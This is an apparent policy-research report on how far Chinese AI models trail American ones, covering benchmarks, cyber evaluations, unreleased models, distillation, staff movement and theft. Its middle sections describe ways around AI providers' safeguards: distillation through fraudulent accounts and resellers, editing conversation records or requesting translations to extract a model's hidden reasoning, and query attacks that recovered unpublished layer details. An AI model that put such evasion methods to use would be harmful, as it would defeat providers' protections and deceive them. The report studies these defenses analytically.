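Epoch and others suspect that open-weight developers train more heavily for public benchmarks. A developer can build reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's and train on them until the score rises, without copying any questions. The model may improve at that kind of task while gaining little elsewhere. A separate problem is that test questions can get into the training data, sometimes by accident.

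Comparisons across many benchmarks fit this suspicion. One simple measure of the gap is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, such as 40%, and an open model doing so. For instance, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, passed several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier. In about 110 such measurements across 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks soon after V4's release, but only 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around R1's release and had grown since.

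Some of the difference may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Closed labs have also had access to parts of some supposedly private tests, which would make the lag look longer than it is. For example, OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

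The broader comparison is stronger evidence of training for the test than CAISI's two software tests, because it covers more tests from more organisations. V4 Pro is 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 behind on the private one, PortBench, which could be a result of such training. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed American model, has almost the same scores as V4 Pro, 73% and 41%, so PortBench may just be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

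The same pattern appeared when CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but scored 40% on a set of cybersecurity challenges, where GPT-5 scored 74%.

### Kimi K3 and the claims of parity

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and assessments of how close it came to the American frontier differed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that a Chinese model had caught up with the American frontier of a few weeks earlier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. An opinion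 piece summarised in OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* called K3 a good model that had not reached the frontier.

Axios relied mainly on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On Arena, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. These results matter to anyone choosing a product, especially since K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. They are less useful for measuring how far a model trails the frontier, because voters often can't tell which of two good answers came from the more capable model.

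The most quoted figure for near-parity has the same problem. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, used Arena's ratings to put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. Those ratings work like chess ratings, so only the difference in points is meaningful. The best models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough for the American model to win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing how often either model wins. Readers can't work out how many months apart the models are from either percentage.

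Moonshot's own results also made K3 look close to the frontier. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested cybersecurity or very long texts. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The lag that scaling01 calculated for K3 depended heavily on the index. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. From early results, scaling01 also calculated a provisional ECI score of 155.5, which put K3 between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch's own score for K3, 157.3, also falls between those two models. Since the ECI draws on a wider range of tests, about five months is the better estimate of K3's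 lag in general ability.

That is a smaller change from the past than the headlines suggested. A model's lag is shortest on its release day and then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. If catching up to an older leading model means scoring at least as high, K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on its release day and K3 was 4.4 months behind on its own. By early September, K3's lag had grown to six months.

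Another way to measure the gap is to forecast how long a follower will take to reach today's best model. By extending the trends, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This forecast isn't directly comparable with backward-looking estimates.

### Cybersecurity

K3 did much worse in the first government tests, published a week after its launch in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target. The strongest American models reached that stage in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

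The institutes also had K3 carry out a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The report contradicts the claim of parity in cyber skills, but it covers no other skills, so it can't settle the question of general ability. K3's overall cyber score also has a wide margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

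Open models trail the frontier by about as many months in cyber capabilities as they do in general ones. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only a closed model from November 2025 on long tasks. UK AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. UK AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap had started to grow again.

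Epoch also found that open models trailed by about seven months in a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

### How quickly open models catch up in each era

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models are catching up faster with each new era of AI development. They divide recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use a separate set of benchmarks for each to measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

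In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI opened that model to developers. In the reasoning era, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each era.

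The halving is less regular than it sounds. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests, and measured against GPT-5.2, the time open models took to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third. The researchers also chose the eras, models and benchmarks, and the series covers only three eras. A more basic problem is that they measure how long open models take to match the model that opened an era, while newer models keep taking the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. An open model can therefore match an era's first leader sooner and still be as far behind the newest one.

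K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined measure, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for daily work. It attributes this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

### The position in December 2026

The American frontier then moved quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter reported that it had scored 174 on the ECI, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Epoch's September trend implied about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of trend. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

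Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index as of December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's December article *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* That ranking does not show how far open models trail closed ones.

To stay within 8 points of Fable 5.2 on the ECI, K3.1 Pro would have to score about 166, some 9 points more than K3. Moonshot released the two models just over three months apart, and the frontier usually gains about 4 points in that time. So the gap in points has probably widened since the summer, unless K3.1 Pro was an unusually large improvement. Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. It raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by more than 2 points between May and September, so small differences between scores from different months mean little.

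The gap in points can widen without an immediate change in the lag. When Fable 5.2 raised the record by 5 points, the gap grew by 5, but the backward-looking lag stayed the same because the date on which American models had passed K3.1 Pro's level had not changed. The jump will lengthen the lag only if Chinese labs take unusually long to make the same improvement.

Cyber scores are also hard to compare because a low score can partly reflect a developer's choice to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%.

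### Models the labs have not released

All these estimates compare released models, but companies use their models internally before release and never release some of them. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

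The lag between what the two countries' labs actually have is

real lag = public lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay

Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of how long American labs hold models back before release. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it took about 114 days to release Fable 5, a related model, to the public. If Chinese models trail by five months in public releases, and American labs hold models back for 114 days and Chinese labs for one month, the real lag would be nearly eight months. The one-month figure is a guess. If Chinese labs held models back as long as American labs do, the real lag would equal the public one.

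By the same formula, the public lag can shrink without China catching up. If American companies hold models back two months longer, the public lag falls by two months while the real lag stays the same. Scaling01 thinks this explains part of K3's apparent success, because the leading American labs were already holding back stronger models in July.

Mythos Preview gives a rough measure of how far a lab's internal models can be ahead of public ones. Anthropic's employees had a version by February 24, when the best public model scored about 156 on the ECI. Scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161 by converting results from Anthropic's own version of the index. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first public model to reach that level, on April 23, so Anthropic was about two months ahead. The employees quoted in November gave no scores for the current internal models, so outsiders cannot convert their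 accounts into a lead in months.

### What would show whether the gap is widening

The evidence up to August 2026 doesn't establish whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The comparison across 17 benchmarks shows it growing after January 2025, while UK AISI and SemiAnalysis both report that open models are catching up faster. Growth rates for individual labs are also inconclusive. Scaling01 estimates that Z.ai has gained about 16 ECI points a year and Moonshot about 14, which is roughly the same rate as OpenAI but slower than Anthropic, which has gained at least 18.

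Small changes are also hard to detect. K3's score has a 90% interval about 5 points wide. If American models gained 2 points a year more than Chinese ones, the gap would take over two years to widen by more than that. Testers could detect such a change sooner by averaging over many models, but not from a single launch.

A convincing measurement of the gap would use a large set of private tasks, including many that take a person days, with new ones added as models master the old ones. The same tester would run every leading American and Chinese model on release, with the same budget and the same rule for ties, for at least a year or two. The tester would report the gap in both points and months, separately for open models and Chinese models.

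The tester would also need confidential access to the strongest internal models on both sides, and the dates when they first reached each score. CAISI is the closest to being able to do this. It has already tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, alongside Chinese models on the same private software test. But Chinese labs have little reason to show an American agency their unreleased models, so any measure of the real gap would still be partly an estimate.

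## How methods spread from labs that keep them secret

Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones even though the leading American labs publish almost nothing about how they build theirs. Some methods get out, and Chinese researchers find others independently. Rivals learn from a launch that something can be done. They can also study the product, hire the people who made it, train on the model's answers or steal the lab's files. The value of secrecy depends on how much rivals can learn in each of these ways and how long it takes them.

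### Knowing that something works

GPT-3 was one of the slowest models to be replicated, even though little about it was secret. OpenAI published most of the training settings in the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, had a model of similar size by August 2021, and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, had one that autumn, but neither company released its weights. The public couldn't download a model as large as GPT-3 until BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM in July 2022, more than two years after the paper.

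A shortage of money and staff explains most of the delay. EleutherAI, a research group that relied mainly on part-time volunteers, began writing its training code in December 2020 and released a model with 20 billion weights in February 2022. It based its settings on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for its own. Meta had plenty of chips and engineers, and its logbook for OPT-175B covers only about 11 weeks.

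Academics reproduced much of AlphaFold 2's performance in about seven months, with limited information about how it worked. DeepMind demonstrated the system at a protein-prediction contest in late 2020 and published the method on July 15, 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and predicted structures directly from sets of related protein sequences, but they didn't know its exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on the contest's proteins, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Some of that gap probably reflects details the academics couldn't guess.

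Once one lab has shown that something is possible, others are willing to spend money on an idea they might have considered too risky before. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. A company can't keep secret that the idea works if it wants to sell the product.

### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case involving language models began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. The table compares OpenAI's disclosures with DeepSeek's paper on R1, published four months later.

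| | OpenAI on o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek on R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Large-scale reinforcement learning on written reasoning | The same, described stage by stage |
| Algorithm | Withheld | GRPO, with its formula |
| Rewards | Withheld | Rules that check answers and run code, plus reward models for general tasks |
| Effect of more training | A graph with no figures for compute | Accuracy at each stage of training |
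| The model's reasoning | A few full examples, and summaries for users | Visible in full |
| Failed approaches | None | Rewards for single steps, and tree search |
| Weights | Private | Downloadable |

DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI announced its own, and Alibaba released one about a week later. Google followed in December. DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, and Moonshot published a different method for its own reasoning model at almost the same time. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, but Epoch AI repeats a rumour that it had reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, the technique stayed secret for less time than the release dates suggest.

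Rivals also had clues before September 2024. Cloutier and colleagues point to OpenAI's 2023 paper on checking each step of a solution and to its hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that search ahead. They say that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024.

Four days after DeepSeek released R1 and published its method, a doctoral student at Berkeley announced that a small team had reproduced the main effect in a small model, trained on a number puzzle for less than $30. Nobody outside the labs had managed even this toy version from OpenAI's announcement.

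### What a product gives away

Customers can measure a model's speed and see its price, both of which depend on its size. Epoch AI uses speed to infer that OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Outsiders can sometimes measure a model more directly. In March 2024, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind sent carefully chosen requests to OpenAI's service and worked out the unpublished width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's layers. They also recovered the complete final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI then changed its service to make the attack harder.

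Competitors also learn from how a product works. Anthropic made Claude Code, its coding agent, generally available in May 2025. Users could watch it search files, run commands and correct its mistakes on their own computers. Google released a similar open-source tool in June, and Alibaba adapted Google's code for its Qwen models in July. Competitors copied the tool easily but took longer to match the ability of the model inside it.

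By observing a model's behavior, a rival can learn what to aim for, but it learns far less about the tasks, rewards and data that produced that behavior. Chinese labs also leave these details out of their own reports.

### Staff, suppliers and talk

An engineer who changes jobs can bring knowledge that competitors can't get by studying a product, such as which experiments failed. Engineers often move between American labs, because California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In summer 2025 Meta hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies for its new AI division, which launched Muse Spark about nine months later. Meta also had enormous computing resources, so it is unclear how much the new hires' knowledge contributed.

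Some senior people have moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent named former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist that December. Lambert and Brand linked a much better Tencent model to the company's new leadership in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 episode of the Interconnects podcast.

But higher pay draws most people toward the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that American pay is about twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek's early success also didn't depend much on people returning. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers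 had never studied or worked outside China.

American rivals probably benefit more from gossip too, since most of the leading labs are in or near San Francisco. Methods can also spread through the specialist companies that sell training tasks to American labs. Lambert and Brand had heard by July 2026 that Chinese labs were starting to buy data as well, and Brand suggested that a trailing lab could buy the same data later at a discount. Neither could say how common this was.

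### What distillation can transfer

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, so a competitor trains on the written answers instead, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.

DeepSeek measured how well this works with its own models. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. According to Epoch AI, the examples came to about 4 billion tokens, far fewer than the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. Epoch AI wrote in one note that the Qwen models were also given R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary training on text in its paper. An outsider could therefore do the same with any model that shows its reasoning.

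| Model | Weights active per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

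The largest student scored close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest reached most of R1's score on MATH, but only about half on science and just over a third on AIME. Results on an easy or narrow test can therefore make distillation look more powerful than it is.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saved in such results. Without it, matching the student models' science scores would have taken several times more pre-training compute, and matching their MATH scores would have taken at least hundreds of times more. For broad ability, Epoch AI estimated a several-fold saving, on thinner evidence. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do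 worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can reduce the compute needed tenfold, which is roughly what the poorer labs would need to make up for having less computing power.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic linked the requests to the labs through IP addresses, account data and, in Moonshot's case, details that matched senior employees' public profiles.

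Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against marking guides, and suggest politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Querying a new model puts its abilities within a rival's reach faster than any other route. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

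Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists figures from Anthropic's September report. The table gives them as daily averages because the periods differ in length.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Daily average in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
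| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

The growth may partly reflect better detection. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026). Anthropic later gave a number five times as large for an overlapping period of about the same length.

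Counts of exchanges are also a poor measure of training data. If each exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax could have collected about 130 billion tokens by February, more than 30 times what DeepSeek needed to train the Qwen student models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to about 1.5 billion tokens, too few to explain much of its progress. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work, since US agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code to write its own software.

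The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further than Anthropic in a joint advisory issued on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure leaves out data obtained by distillation.

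The advisory's evidence on DeepSeek is weaker than its tone suggests. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until August and September 2025. Most of the 12, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released under a licence that lets anyone build on them. The agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, but these details don't support the claim that distillation was the core of DeepSeek's original achievement.

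The most serious claim about a recent model came in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5 in early June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, gave more credit to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind K3 in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

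The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out, and none of the six named in September answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek had given a partial answer earlier, in exchanges with Nature's reviewers published in September 2025. Its researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train V3 might have contained text written by those models.

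The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). American labs do distill their own models, but Anthropic objects to fake accounts and to customers breaking its terms, and the ministry's point about the technique doesn't address that objection.

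### Why distillation can't replace reinforcement learning

DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which then scored 47% on AIME. A model of the same size trained only to copy R1's reasoning, a method called distillation, scored 72.6%. Distillation worked better and took less computing power, but it was possible only because R1 already existed. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

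A student model trained on Claude's transcripts learns from situations that Claude got into. If the student makes a mistake that Claude would never make, the transcripts may not show how to recover. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, so it can correct the student's errors. This difference matters more for agents, which may take hundreds of steps and can go wrong at any of them.

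Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes Interconnects, argues that distillation is becoming less important. Labs use another model's transcripts early in post-training to teach their model basic agent behavior, then rely mostly on reinforcement learning. In his discussion with Brand, Lambert guessed that this head start was worth "a few months on a specific domain". He also said researchers still don't know how to choose a teacher. Many have used stronger models to try to improve on a well-known open dataset written by an old Qwen model, and have failed.

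The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a rival can use a strong American model to grade its own model's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for grading and that labs also use Claude to write new tasks, which gives his argument some support.

Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them through Claude or GPT would be too slow and "insanely expensive". But a leading Chinese lab could afford it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $5 per million input tokens, so it could read 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each for $1.5 million, or attempts ten times longer for $15 million. Lambert's objection about speed is stronger, because thousands of chips may sit idle until grades arrive from a distant service. DeepSeek's case also supports Lambert, because even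 if the company had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, they would have covered only 0.5% of a run with 30 million attempts.

### American measures against distillation

US officials spent much of 2026 discussing distillation, which no US law clearly prohibits. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. A White House memo followed in April. Kratsios argued that models built this way might not keep their abilities as American companies got better at detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. In July, Treasury Secretary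 Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

The September advisory recommended that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. The Next Web objected to altering answers because a company that wrongly suspected an ordinary customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so.

The companies' own defenses have probably had more effect. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, Anthropic estimated that it had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic mainly protects Claude's reasoning. In its tests, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. That difference is larger than the one CAISI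 found between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same test. Anthropic now stops new accounts from editing the record of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract reasoning, and filters out requests such as those to translate the reasoning into another language. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic.

Cutting the tokens a lab collects by 90% might not be enough. A lab that had been collecting MiniMax's 130 billion would still get 13 billion, three times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. After a 99% cut, it would get 1.3 billion. Distillers can also use other companies' models. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes a large Chinese market in resold access to Claude at 70 to 90% below the official price. Professors, students and programmers use this market too, and some resellers sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese labs,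 which can therefore buy Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic.

The first sign that the defenses are slowing a Chinese lab came in late November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said new restrictions on renting chips abroad could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. That week, Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one.

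### Theft

American officials often call distillation theft, but no court is known to have ruled that a Chinese lab's distillation was illegal. Stealing internal files is clearly a crime, and prosecutors have proved such theft in at least one important AI case.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and copied more than a thousand over the following year. He was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Aschenbrenner cited his indictment as a warning. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

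The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They would have helped someone build a data center for training large models, but prosecutors didn't accuse Ding of taking the recipe for a Google model. The trial also didn't show that any Chinese company trained a competitive model with his help. The case proves that one employee could take a great deal from a major lab over many months, but it provides little evidence of how far such thefts have helped China catch up.

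Other cases are less relevant or remain unproven. Engineers from Google and Apple have pleaded guilty to taking secrets about self-driving cars. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok models to OpenAI, another American company. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and read employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. Successful spies may leave no trace, so there may be more theft than the public record shows.

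### Spread in both directions

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that copying helps trailing labs less than it seems to, because the leaders copy too. If both sides adopt the same method and gain equally from it, a lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power still has the same disadvantage. When only one side publishes, the secretive side should even benefit more, because it gets its rival's methods immediately, while its rival gets its methods only after a delay.

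Some evidence suggests that American labs read Chinese papers. Shortly after R1's release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that labs in both countries would soon apply DeepSeek's efficiency methods to much larger training runs. But outsiders can't check how much OpenAI or Anthropic has borrowed, since neither publishes its architecture. DeepSeek's borrowing from American labs is easier to see because it credits its sources, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models for the technique in V4. The secretive labs therefore contribute some methods to others, but much less than they receive.

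Ho also doubts that followers save much on research. MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could adopt the leaders' results. He cites a finding from economics that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3%. That benefit is too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

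The argument works well for published methods but poorly for distillation, as Ho acknowledges. Followers can gain a lot from copying the answers of the leaders' models, while the leaders have little to gain from copying those of weaker models. Protecting Claude's hidden reasoning is therefore more valuable than protecting most of what a technical report would contain.

### How many months secrecy buys

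The time until a rival catches up overstates the value of secrecy, because the rival would need time to train a model even if it had the recipe. Subtracting that time gives a rough estimate of the delay secrecy caused in the o1 case. DeepSeek took 130 days to release R1. The $294,000 it reported for R1's own training pays for 147,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour, or about 12 days on the 512 chips it used. If DeepSeek also needed about a month to prepare data and test the result, OpenAI's secrecy delayed it by about three months. If a new training run takes about three months, as Ho assumes, the delay was little more than a month.

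The result is similar for the agent era. Open models matched Claude Opus 4.5 in about five months and GPT-5.2 in six. Subtracting Ho's three months leaves two or three months, some of which is probably due to scarce chips rather than missing knowledge. Secrecy about a major method therefore probably delays competitors by one to three months after the product's launch. A lab also gains any time it keeps the model to itself before launch, which was seven months for GPT-4.

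This is far less than the years Aschenbrenner expected, but his forecast depended on much tighter security than the labs have adopted, so their experience hasn't tested it. The estimate also covers only single large ideas. A lab's advantage from hundreds of small improvements and private datasets may last longer, and outsiders can't tell when a rival has caught up on those.

The next major method will be the best test of whether secrecy has become more valuable. It will have if OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with a clearly new ability and no other lab with enough chips reproduces it within six months. Chinese models released in 2027 will also show whether the defenses against distillation work. If the defenses work, these models should fall behind most in coding and tool use, where Chinese labs relied on Claude, and less in fields where those labs trained their own models from the start.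 Slower progress in all fields would suggest that the new limits on chips are the cause instead.

Secrecy would delay rivals much longer if the leading labs stopped selling their best models. Rivals would have no product to study and no model outputs to train on, and might not know that a new method worked. They would have to learn the method from departing employees, steal it or discover it themselves.

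## How much progress comes from methods and how much from compute

A rival that learns a method one to three months late loses only that many months of progress from methods. Most estimates put progress from methods at several-fold a year, so the rival could make up for the delay with less than twice as much compute. Compute therefore matters more than secrecy as long as methods keep spreading this quickly. Studies that divide past progress between methods and compute also give compute the larger share at the frontier, but they rely on poor data about the leading models and disagree about what counts as a method.

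### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a formula to results from hundreds of language models, relating each model's performance to its size, training data and date. They counted any improvement explained by the date as progress in methods. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the result as methods becoming about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

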